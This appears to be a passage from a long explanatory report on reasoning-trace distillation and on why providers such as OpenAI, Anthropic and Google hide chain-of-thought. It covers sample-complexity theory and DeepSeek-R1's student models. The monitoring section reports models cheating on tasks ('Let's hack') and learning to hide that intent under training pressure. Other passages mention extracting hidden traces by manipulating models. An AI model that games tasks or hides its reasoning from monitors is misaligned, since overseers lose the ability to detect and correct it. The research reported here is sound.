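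Joshi and colleagues also proved a version of Malach's universal result. They replaced the weighted sum with a rule that runs a Turing machine directly. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To write the next token, the rule searches the trace for the symbol now under the machine's head, much as an attention layer would, then looks up the matching instruction in a table.

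This rule is very easy to learn from traces. At each step, the learner works out the machine's state and the symbol it was reading, then copies the next token into the matching table entry. A machine with 100 states and three tape symbols has 300 instructions. For such a machine, the paper's general formula gives about 385,000 traces as enough to guarantee at most 1% error with 99% confidence, whether the machine runs for a thousand steps or a billion.

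The same number of answers would be enough to identify a program that fits, but finding it would require searching an enormous number of possible tables. This is the most favorable case for traces, because each trace is a full log of the program's execution.

### How much one trace is worth

The bounds so far treat all traces of a given length alike, although some traces reveal far more than others. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure the difference by asking how well a trace exposes a wrong rule. For a rule h whose answers are wrong on more than a share ε of inputs, they calculate

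−log Pr[h gives the same steps and the same answer as the true rule].

The CoT information, I(ε), is the smallest such value over all these wrong rules, so it describes the one that is hardest to detect. A wrong rule survives one trace with probability at most e^(−I(ε)), and m traces with probability at most e^(−m·I(ε)). With N candidate rules, the learner can therefore exclude every bad one, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

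m = (log N + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

traces. With answers alone, the corresponding formula has ε in place of I(ε), so the ratio I(ε)/ε indicates how many answer-only examples one trace is worth.

Suppose a learner is learning a tax formula. The closest wrong formula gives a different final bill on just over 1% of returns, but a different intermediate line on half of them. The CoT information is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, so one worksheet showing the intermediate lines gives as much information as about 69 final bills. With a million candidate formulas, the learner needs 27 worksheets or about 1,840 bills to reach 99% confidence.

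The value of a trace ranges from nothing, when its steps are unrelated to the answer, to so much that a single example is enough, when it spells out the whole rule. In Altabaa and colleagues' simulations of simple state machines and repeated weighted sums, the number of examples needed with and without the steps closely matched their theory's predictions. They also proved a matching limit, showing that with fewer than log(1/δ)/I(ε) traces, there is a probability of at least δ that some bad rule still fits everything the learner has seen.

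The measure counts only examples, not computing time. By this worst-case standard, a parity trace is no more informative than an answer, because the wrong sets that are hardest to exclude fit half of the examples whether or not the steps are shown. Yet the steps make an otherwise hopeless search easy.

Traces never make learning harder in principle when the true rule is among the student's candidates, but they can do harm when it is not. Suppose a student could match all the teacher's answers but could not produce the teacher's steps. Every rule available to the student then fits the traces equally badly, so the traces cannot help it choose a rule. It would do better to ignore the steps and train on the answers. A small student could face a mild form of this problem if its teacher's reasoning steps are too large for it to reproduce.

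### Newer bounds and their limits

Joshi and colleagues left open whether the factor log T is necessary. Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2026 that the number of traces need not depend on their length. Their bound has another factor, the dual VC dimension, which is about D for linear rules but can be as large as 2ᴰ⁺¹ for others. For D = 20, that is about 2 million, so the new bound can be far worse than the old one unless the traces are extremely long.

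Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, remove both factors with bagging, an old technique. They train several predictors on random resamples of the traces and let them vote on each token. The predictors fail at different steps, but at any one step most of them are usually right. For 99% confidence, 18 predictors are enough for traces of 1,000 tokens, and 28 are enough for traces of a million.

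With two possible tokens, this method needs the fewest traces possible, no more than for learning a single token. With a larger vocabulary, the number it needs exceeds the minimum by at most a logarithmic factor. The thousandfold penalty in Malach's bound came from learning each position separately, so long reasoning is not inherently that much harder to imitate.

A single predictor can then replace the voters. It learns from traces the voters write for new questions, so this stage needs more questions but no more traces from the original teacher.

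Hanneke and colleagues proved that when a learner sees only the answers and not the steps, no single measure like VC dimension can determine for which families the number of examples needed grows more slowly than the length of the chain. A provider could not assume that longer hidden reasoning makes a model harder to imitate.

All these length-free bounds assume that the teacher always writes the same trace for the same question and that the student's family contains a rule that matches it exactly. Commercial models choose their tokens partly at random, and a small student can rarely match a large teacher. Altabaa and colleagues cite a result showing that when the student cannot match the teacher, its error relative to the best it could achieve must grow with the length of the sequence, for a broad range of training objectives. They also cite simple planning tasks on which next-token training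 with teacher forcing fails to produce an accurate predictor, so having the full trace does not guarantee that a student will learn from it.

### What carries over to a pretrained student

The hardness theorems guarantee only that an efficient learner that sees only answers and starts with no prior knowledge will fail on some functions in a family. Cryptographers turn this kind of hardness into security by choosing keys at random from a set in which almost every key is hard to find. Nobody chose the skills of a commercial reasoning model this way, and they may well be among the functions that are easier to learn.

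Danhofer and colleagues give examples of functions that are easy to learn without being shown any steps. One is the family of staircase functions, in which simple patterns combine into more complicated ones. A network trained by gradient descent on only inputs and answers can find the simple patterns first and build on them. They take the success of deep learning as a sign that many real problems have this kind of helpful structure. This is an inference from experience, since there is no theorem for determining which real problems have it.

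A copier also starts with a model that has read a huge number of worked solutions. In the theory, a learner that sees only answers struggles mostly because there are too many candidate rules to check, even though the answers are enough to identify the right one. If pretraining has narrowed the candidates to a thousand plausible methods, the cryptographic barrier doesn't apply, because the student can try each method and keep whichever gives the teacher's answers.

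Reinforcement learning is a search of this kind, and its success depends on how often the student already gets a whole solution right. Suppose a problem takes 1,000 steps, a single mistake ruins the answer, and mistakes are independent. A student that gets each step right 99.9% of the time solves the problem in 37% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, which takes a lot of computation but is possible. At 90%, its chance is about 1 in 10⁴⁶, and it will never find a correct attempt to learn from. Real models can notice and repair mistakes, so these figures understate their chances, but they show how strongly the value of practice depends on the student's initial accuracy.

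Seeing part of the reasoning can greatly improve these odds. Suppose the student that gets each step right 90% of the time also has a summary with ten correct intermediate results, spaced evenly through the solution. It can search for each stretch of 100 steps separately and check the result, which takes about 38,000 attempts per stretch. Ten such searches are feasible. This works only if the summary contains results that the student can check. The GPT-5.4 mini summary in the opening section listed the steps without numbers, so it would not have helped in this way.

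The impossibility of learning from answers therefore does not apply to a pretrained student. The student still has to search more than it would if it were shown the steps. The extra search is small for problems near its current ability but can still be prohibitive for problems far beyond it. A copier can reduce the search by starting with easier problems, or by paying for help only on the questions the student gets wrong.

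The positive half of the theory holds up better. If a trace divides a hard problem into inferences that are each easy to learn, a student that already makes many of those inferences should need fewer examples than the theorems allow for. But distillation may not work this way in practice. The theorems assume correct traces, yet Li and colleagues' student still improved when 70% of the digits in its traces were random. It had also seen only a few thousand traces, far too few to teach a model mathematics from scratch, so they probably helped it use knowledge it already had. The theorems do not cover that kind of learning, so how much hiding traces would hinder such a student has to be measured by experiment.

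## OpenAI's decision to hide the reasoning of o1

OpenAI first hid a model's reasoning traces on September 12, 2024, when it released o1-preview, an early version of o1. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes the model's performance to its chain of thought. During reinforcement learning, o1 learned to split difficult steps into simpler ones, catch its own mistakes and drop an approach that was not working. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%.

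Users of o1 saw the answer and a model-written summary of the chain of thought. OpenAI admitted that hiding the full chain of thought had disadvantages, and it trained o1 to repeat any useful ideas from it in the answer to make up for some of them. The announcement also included o1-preview's full chain of thought on several difficult problems. So few examples are of little use to a copier, because the student model's capabilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier can collect, as the Frontier Model Forum notes.

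### Monitoring and competition

OpenAI said it had weighed several factors, including user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. It explained only the monitoring option at any length.

OpenAI hoped to read the traces for signs of misbehavior, such as an attempt to manipulate the user. A trace is useful for this only if the model writes freely. If OpenAI rewarded o1 for polite traces that followed company policy, the model might learn to write acceptable traces and misbehave anyway. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the traces this way, so they might contain things OpenAI did not want users to see.

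Later research supports the first part of this argument. OpenAI tested a model of the same class as o1 and found that it often stated its intentions openly in its traces. Before cheating on a task, it might write "Let's hack", which a second language model could flag. But when OpenAI applied strong training pressure to the traces themselves, models could learn to hide their intent and still misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring traces can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

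In the original announcement, OpenAI says that it cannot train policy compliance onto o1's chain of thought if the chain is to show the model's unaltered thinking. This is in some tension with its report, in the same announcement, that it taught o1 the company's safety rules and how to reason about them in its chain of thought. Perhaps OpenAI taught the rules without penalizing traces that broke them, but the announcement does not explain how the two claims fit together.

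The monitoring argument is a good reason to leave the trace untrained but a weaker reason to hide it, because a user who reads a trace does not change what the model wrote. A provider could show the raw text with a warning and still monitor it. The argument supports hiding the trace only with a further premise, such as that user complaints would push the provider into cleaning up the trace through training. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) raises another possibility, which the company calls much more speculative. If models learn during training that their thoughts will be displayed, they might start to think less predictably or hide some of those thoughts.

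The commercial argument for hiding the chain of thought is that rivals could use it to copy the model. A rival can train on a trace whether or not its language is polite, and Li and colleagues' experiments with random digits suggest that the trace need not even be accurate. A provider worried about copying would therefore hide even a thoroughly cleaned-up trace. It could still safely let a few trusted auditors read the raw traces, since a copier needs them in bulk.

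More recently, providers have described copying as a safety problem. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20, 2026) presented the protection of exact reasoning traces as important for safety, particularly in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) repeats the Forum's warning about copies that lack the original's safeguards. The safety and commercial arguments call for the same measures, so a provider's behavior does not show which matters more to it.

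### From visible thoughts to summaries

Competition soon led OpenAI to show more of its models' reasoning. In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that shows its full trace. OpenAI's models at the time showed only a high-level overview, and according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), this made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their prompts.

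On February 6, 2025, OpenAI announced a fuller display of the chain of thought for o3-mini, then its latest reasoning model, but users still could not see the raw trace. iClarified's *OpenAI Announces Updated 'Chain of Thought' for o3-mini* (2025) reported that an extra step reviewed the raw text and removed unsafe content before users saw anything. Some users were unimpressed, including one quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI changes ChatGPT o3-mini to work more like DeepSeek-R1* who complained that it was "still a summary and not real CoT". The case for monitoring had not changed since September, so the fuller display suggests that competition had a good deal of influence on how much OpenAI showed.

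When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025, it showed users almost all of the model's thinking in raw form. The company hoped this would help users check answers, and noted that its researchers had looked for deception by using contradictions between a model's thoughts and its statements. It also thought people would find the traces interesting. It had not given the trace the training that shapes Claude's personality, and it warned users to expect some wrong or half-formed thoughts. OpenAI also believed that the model should be free to think without such training, but had chosen to hide the result. Anthropic called the display a research preview and said it would reconsider showing the thinking of later models.

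Within three months, Anthropic reversed its decision to show Claude's full thinking. (The dates in its model names are February 19, 2025 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and May 14, 2025 for the first Claude 4 models.) *Differences in thinking across model versions*, from AWS, a cloud company that also sells access to Claude, states that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returns the full thinking, while Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy of the full text. Anthropic said that summaries kept all the benefits of thinking "while preventing misuse". For a while, the first few lines of each summary stayed more detailed to help developers improve their prompts.

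Anthropic has since gone further by returning no thinking text from models after Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 unless the developer asks for a summary, according to *Thinking*, its current guide for developers.

In 2025 Google also switched from showing Gemini's thoughts to showing summaries, which it describes as synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts. Researchers had already trained a model on a thousand Gemini traces by then.

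Full traces now come mainly from models whose developers release the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), such as DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers can record every token it writes, so the developer cannot hide the trace.

### What users receive now

As of late 2026, none of the three large closed providers offers the raw trace through its standard interface. The table compares what developers get, according to OpenAI's and Anthropic's current guides and Google's *Gemini thinking*.

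| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | On request, sometimes only after the customer verifies its organization | On request for newer models, by default for older ones | Optional, and may be empty |
| Encrypted copy of the reasoning | Yes, when OpenAI does not store the conversation | Yes, with each block of thinking | Yes, with each thought step |

OpenAI charges for hidden reasoning at the same rate as visible output and reports how many tokens the model used, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. If a customer sets the token limit too low, the model can use it all on reasoning, and the customer pays for a response with no visible text. OpenAI suggests that new users leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. Anthropic also charges for the full trace, so leaving out the summary makes the answer arrive sooner but does not lower the price.

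The content of the summaries varies a great deal. In one example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks for the capital of France. The summary spends about 75 words on a plan to be brief, and the answer is six words long. An example from Anthropic's guide asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Here the summary gives the whole calculation:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147

462 = 3 × 147 + 21

147 = 7 × 21 + 0

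The last divisor, 21, is the answer. A student model trained on this summary would miss very little, but it would learn almost nothing from the French one. Anthropic uses a separate model to write its summaries and says they preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, which are also what someone trying to copy the model would want.

A model often has to stop in the middle of a task to use a tool, such as a weather service, and the encrypted copy lets it continue from its earlier reasoning when the result comes back. If the provider does not store the conversation, the customer must resend the whole history with every request. The provider therefore encrypts the trace, the customer sends it back unread, and the provider's server decrypts it for the model. Google's *Thought signatures* explains that a request in the middle of a series of tool calls fails if a required copy is missing.

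As one safeguard against distillation, OpenAI limits how customers can reuse these copies. It removes the reasoning if the customer switches to another family of models or to a less capable model, or if a different organization sends it. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also removes the reasoning if the customer has edited an earlier part of the conversation. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) explains that this stops customers from changing the context around old reasoning and then persuading the model to reveal it. Copiers had by then extracted some hidden traces by manipulating models.

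The same rule can affect honest developers. If an agent reads a long file and the developer later shortens the file's text in the history to save space, OpenAI removes the reasoning that followed it. Deleting the whole item does not by itself have this effect. Anthropic has a different safeguard, in that several of its newer models may refuse requests to write out their internal reasoning as part of the answer.

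### The case against hiding, and the providers' replies

O'Shei, who develops AI software, objects that users pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. If a model uses 10,000 tokens of reasoning to write a 500-token answer, the customer cannot read 95% of the output they pay for. OpenAI reports the number of tokens, but the customer has no text to check it against.

Hidden reasoning also makes errors harder to diagnose. If an agent deletes the wrong file, a log of its actions shows the command but not whether the model misread an instruction, confused two files or ignored a warning. O'Shei accepts that a reasoning trace is not always reliable but argues that it often gives the first sign that an autonomous process is going wrong. Without it, the process can run for longer before anyone notices. In some cases, O'Shei writes, seeing the trace allows someone to stop a destructive action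 before it does damage.

In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the model's reasoning in the session logs that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, saves to disk. McCanna expected to find the reasoning there but found only a 600-character signature that Anthropic alone can decrypt. According to McCanna, customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full text of the reasoning.

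The API may omit even the summary of the model's reasoning. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, developers reported that they had requested summaries from o3 and not received them. The reply was that this was known and expected under certain conditions, particularly when the model had access to tools. Tasks that involve tools are often the ones for which a developer most needs a record of what the model did.

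In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning a model writes in its visible answer with its internal trace to see whether they match. They used only open models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, because the major providers' terms restrict reverse engineering, automated collection of outputs and the training of competing models. These open models are far less capable than the leading commercial ones, so findings about their reasoning may not carry over. These terms also make it hard for anyone the provider has not invited to check its claims about what monitoring can detect.

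The providers' main response to developers is that summaries and well-explained answers give them most of what they need. This is reasonable for someone who wants to understand an answer, but less convincing for someone looking for the cause of an error, because the summary may omit or garble the step that went wrong. The GPT-5.4 mini summary in the opening section was unreliable even on a simple problem.

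The raw text might also be less helpful than critics of hiding it expect. Willison (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, quotes part of a trace that researchers recovered from GPT-5.5, in which the model plans some web design. The trace is in terse shorthand, with lines such as "Need maybe not need", and Willison concludes that it wasn't meant for people to read. A programmer could probably still learn something from it, such as which files the model planned to change.

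A more serious difficulty is that a trace may not show why the model acted as it did. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it reported that models very often base decisions on factors they do not mention in their thinking. It added in a later article that there is no specific reason why a reported chain of thought must accurately reflect the model's true reasoning. This weakens the case for showing traces to customers and the case for monitoring them equally. If a trace is reliable enough for a provider to check for misbehavior, it should also help a customer looking for a mistake.

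Providers also point out that traces can contain private or hazardous material. Lu and colleagues cite research showing that a trace can leak personal information even when the final answer leaves it out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* likewise warns that extracted reasoning can reveal information withheld from the answer. Anthropic expected the raw thinking of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to include harmful content in rare cases, on subjects such as child safety, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. It did not try to prevent this, because the model might need to consider such material to reach a harmless answer. Anthropic also worried that people could study the visible reasoning to find better ways around the model's safeguards.

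Anthropic encrypted hazardous passages in the trace and showed a message in their place. A provider can therefore withhold such material without hiding every trace, although its filter has to search a lot of text, and users will see anything it misses. But filtering does little to prevent copying, because a student model would learn from the harmless text that remains.

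## The DeepSeek-R1 distillations

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released six smaller models that it had trained to imitate R1's traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the work, and Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in Nature that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The six smaller models show how much a model can gain from visible traces, while R1 shows what a developer could achieve when OpenAI was hiding the traces of o1.

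### Six students trained on the same traces

The students all learned from the same 804,745 examples. About 600,000 of them contain reasoning, mostly about mathematics and code. DeepSeek had a model attempt each question several times and kept only the correct attempts. It checked some attempts with fixed rules and others by having DeepSeek-V3, its general chat model, compare them with a known answer. It also threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read. The other 200,000 or so examples cover tasks such as writing and translation, and DeepSeek took many of them from the data it had used to train V3. The mathematics examples average about 6,100 tokens and the code examples about 7,400, and the whole collection comes to about 4.3 billion tokens.

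In one published example, the problem is to find the positive integer n that makes a certain minimum a whole number. The model starts with a geometric picture, switches to calculus and finds that the minimum is √(n⁴ + 289). The trace then contains a remark that this seems too simple, followed by a recheck of the five steps. The model next factors 289 in two ways, rules one out, gets n = 12 and confirms that 12⁴ + 289 is 145². The written answer after the trace repeats the derivation but omits the recheck and the final confirmation.

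The students were existing open models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek trained each on the collection for two or three passes, using only supervised fine-tuning. It expected reinforcement learning to improve them substantially but left it out to show what distillation could do alone.

The first three columns of the table give the average percentage of problems solved in one attempt. AIME and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, and LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems. Codeforces is a contest site that gives each competitor a rating.

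| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 57.5 | 1633 |
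| Version of R1 that wrote the traces | 74.0 | 95.9 | 63.5 | 1687 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 32.9 | 759 |

The reasoning traces came from an intermediate version of R1, after the first of its two rounds of reinforcement learning, although DeepSeek describes the examples as R1's. The larger students performed almost as well as that version. The 32-billion-parameter student came within two points of it on both mathematics tests and matched its Codeforces rating, but was six points behind on LiveCodeBench. The teacher has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

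A student can outperform the model that generated its traces. DeepSeek also trained its own 671-billion-parameter base model on the collection, as a step towards the final R1, and the result scored 78.1% on AIME. This was four points higher than the version that generated the traces, probably because the filter had removed incorrect attempts.

The smallest student learned mathematics much better than code. Its MATH-500 score was 86% of R1's, but its LiveCodeBench score was about a quarter of R1's and well below GPT-4o's.

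When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts, the students also scored higher than they did on single attempts. The 7-billion-parameter student's AIME score rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, and the 70-billion-parameter student reached 86.7%, the same as R1 with majority voting. A model whose most common answer is usually right, but whose single attempts are often wrong, is a good candidate for reinforcement learning.

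These scores warrant some caution. DeepSeek compared the students with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not with the same models before training, so the table doesn't show how much each student gained. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth more than three points. DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten words with a test question, but acknowledged that this could not catch paraphrases.

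### The same base model with and without traces

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model by reinforcement learning alone, on questions in mathematics, code and science. The training ran for more than 10,000 steps, and at each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of more than five million attempts.

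The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the same base model trained on the traces scored 72.6%. The distilled model also scored higher on LiveCodeBench (57.2% against 40.2%), GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test (62.1% against 55.0%), and MATH-500 (94.3% against 91.6%). With a majority vote over 64 attempts, the model trained by reinforcement learning reached 60.0% on AIME, well below the distilled model's single-attempt score.

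For a model of this size, then, training on a strong teacher's output worked better than a long run of reinforcement learning. This result does not show how much of the advantage came from the traces. The teacher was about twenty times the size of the student and had been through its own reinforcement learning, so the student's score partly reflects computing that DeepSeek had already done. The student and the model trained by reinforcement learning also used different data. DeepSeek did not train a third copy on the same answers with the traces removed, which is what a copier gets when a provider hides them. Li and colleagues compared training with and without traces on a much smaller scale, and found that the student without traces ended up worse than it started.

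DeepSeek's reported figures give a rough idea of how much work a copier can avoid. Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, took about 101,000 processor-hours, and training R1 took another 41,000. Creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, the training cost about $284,000 and the data $10,000. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the base model cost roughly another $6 million.

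Small models may gain the most from training on traces. DeepSeek's first experiments with reinforcement learning used models of 7 and 16 billion parameters. Their outputs became longer and more repetitive, but their AIME scores improved little. DeepSeek saw large gains only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. If this holds generally, hiding traces is a bigger obstacle for a developer with little computing power than for a large company that can run its own reinforcement learning.

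Javaheri and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since reinforcement learning beat distillation in nearly all their tests. But most of their student models learned from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had itself been trained by the same kind of reinforcement learning, so they could learn little from it that they could not learn through reinforcement learning directly. The mathematics tests were also easier than AIME. Distillation probably helps most when the teacher is far better than the student could become through reinforcement learning, which is usually the case when someone copies a leading commercial model.

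### Whether training extends what a model can solve

A model's score can rise because it solves problems it could not solve before, or only because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve sometimes. The difference can be seen in pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. R1, for example, solves 79.8% of AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts.

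Yue and colleagues (2025) treat pass@k for large k as a model's "reasoning boundary". Javaheri and colleagues list them among those who argue that distillation usually outperforms reinforcement learning, and list Chu and colleagues (2025) and Huan and colleagues (2025) on the other side. The results from Javaheri and colleagues partly support both sides, because reinforcement learning does better with one attempt and distillation does better with many.

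DeepSeek's comparison fits this pattern only in part. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model did better both in a single attempt and in the majority vote over 64 attempts. A majority vote is a stricter test than pass@k, because a problem that the model trained by reinforcement learning solved only once or twice in 64 attempts would count towards its pass@k score but not towards its majority-vote score of 60.0%.

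The choice of student model also matters. Javaheri and colleagues warn that experiments on some Qwen models have led to conclusions about reinforcement learning that do not hold for other model families, and DeepSeek's comparison used a Qwen model. It is therefore still unclear how far reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. There is better evidence that training on a strong teacher's traces can extend it, which is what matters to a provider deciding whether to show those traces.

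### How R1-Zero learned without demonstrations

By its own account, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without reasoning traces from a stronger model. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model trained only to continue text, and applied reinforcement learning. The prompt required the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers, but did not specify how to reason. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another for following the format.

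The training method, called GRPO, compares attempts at the same question with one another. If the 16 attempts earn rewards r₁, …, r₁₆, attempt i receives the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Training then favors the attempts with positive scores. Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format and four are correct. Each correct one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is correct, it scores about +3.9, so a rare success has a large effect. If all fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

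Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, while its outputs grew much longer. It also picked up habits such as checking its work and trying another approach, without seeing examples of them during this training. Words like "mistake", "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The model hardly ever wrote "wait" early on, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it far more after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt, and accuracy jumped. The longer limit may account for some of the late increase in "wait".

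R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek selected a few thousand of them and had human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more conversational style. DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on the rewritten traces and applied reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to write the traces in the large collection, trained the base model on that collection and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. These steps raised the Codeforces rating from 1444 to 2029 but added less than two points on AIME, so R1-Zero already had most of R1's ability in competition mathematics.

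R1 performed about as well as o1. OpenAI's December 2024 version of o1 scored 79.2% on AIME, against 79.8% for R1, and had a Codeforces rating of 2061, against 2029 for R1. If DeepSeek's account is right, hiding o1's traces delayed a capable competitor by four months at most. OpenAI had also announced that o1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which may have been a more useful hint than a few traces.

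"Without demonstrations" describes only the reinforcement learning, though. The base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, including much mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* credits this text with giving it plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to build on. In Tsilivis and colleagues' parity experiments, too, a model had to produce some correct traces before rewards could make them more common. R1-Zero's first correct traces came from pretraining on text that people, and to some extent other models, had published on the web.

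### The dispute over R1's training data

On January 29, 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had claimed the day before that there was substantial evidence of this. O'Brien and Chan (2025) noted in *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* that neither OpenAI nor Sacks had disclosed anything specific. Bass and Ghaffary (2025) reported in *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* that Microsoft was also looking into whether a group linked to DeepSeek had taken OpenAI data.

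According to Scientific American, DeepSeek told Nature's peer reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that the base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denies that it intentionally added such answers in the last phase of pretraining.

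Neither statement covers the roughly 200,000 non-reasoning examples that DeepSeek used later, and the company has not published its full training data, so outsiders cannot verify much of this. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as a published one could be. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face who refereed the paper, could not be completely sure that R1 was not trained on OpenAI examples. But he thought the results of other labs' attempts to replicate the method showed that DeepSeek probably would not have needed any.

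DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released in August 2024, the month before o1, so its original training data could not have included o1's outputs. It then scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. On AIME 2025, whose problems were new, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. The experiment shows that a model's reasoning can improve a good deal without any help from o1, but not that DeepSeek reached R1's much higher scores in that way.

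Whether DeepSeek or OpenAI is right matters less than one might expect for judging the value of hiding traces. If DeepSeek's account is correct, reinforcement learning replaced the traces it could not see. Even if OpenAI is right, DeepSeek may have had only answers and summaries from o1, or outputs from models such as GPT-4o that had no hidden reasoning, and these were enough to help it catch up. R1 would support the case for hiding traces only if DeepSeek had obtained the hidden traces themselves and could not have built R1 without them. OpenAI did not address that in its January 2025 statement, though accusations against DeepSeek resurfaced in 2026.

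### Open traces since R1

R1 also gave developers who wanted to imitate a reasoning model another source of traces. DeepSeek released it under the MIT License, which puts almost no limits on use, and by September 2025 people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Anyone with enough computing power could produce long reasoning traces in any quantity without breaking a provider's terms or risking a blocked account. Public collections of R1's traces, such as OpenThoughts, let developers avoid the cost of running the model.

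A closed provider can therefore no longer stop a copier from learning what long reasoning looks like by hiding its traces. Hiding them protects only what they would teach beyond the traces of the best open models. That may still be a lot in areas where the closed model is well ahead, but it shrinks with each better open model. A copier also needs few traces to get started. The s1 model, which soon followed, was trained on a thousand.

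By 2026, newer open models had long overtaken the R1 students, but distillation from open models had become routine. According to Interconnects, Nvidia's latest Nemotron models relied heavily on Chinese open-weight models for their training, and the Olmo models from the research institute Ai2 learned from a mix of open and closed models. Even a large company may copy a competitor. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

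It has also become harder to say which models count as distilled. Interconnects gives the example of a developer who uses a GPT model to make training data for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text. The developer runs the program on a huge number of documents and trains a new language model on the results. The new model depends indirectly on GPT, even though it was not trained on any GPT traces or answers.

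Western academics and smaller companies now rely heavily on Chinese open-weight models. Interconnects sees no immediate substitute and estimates that building new models that people would widely adopt takes at least six months.

Interconnects also reports investor Kevin Xu's argument that distillation may suit the leading American companies, because competitors who depend on it will never learn the techniques needed to take the lead. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise concludes that distillation is economical and effective but that further advances may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. According to DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero, however, the company had already learned to train a reasoning model without a teacher model.

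## One thousand Gemini traces and the s1 model

DeepSeek trained its student models on about 800,000 examples. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tried to teach a model to reason with only 1,000. Their teacher model was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental, which still displayed its thinking in early 2025, before Google switched to summaries.

### Choosing the questions

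The s1 researchers began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources, mostly mathematics competitions but also science olympiads, law school entrance tests and crosswords. Two small sets were new, one of 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral exams in statistics and the other of 23 brain-teasers of the kind trading firms use in job interviews. Gemini attempted every question, and they saved its trace and answer.

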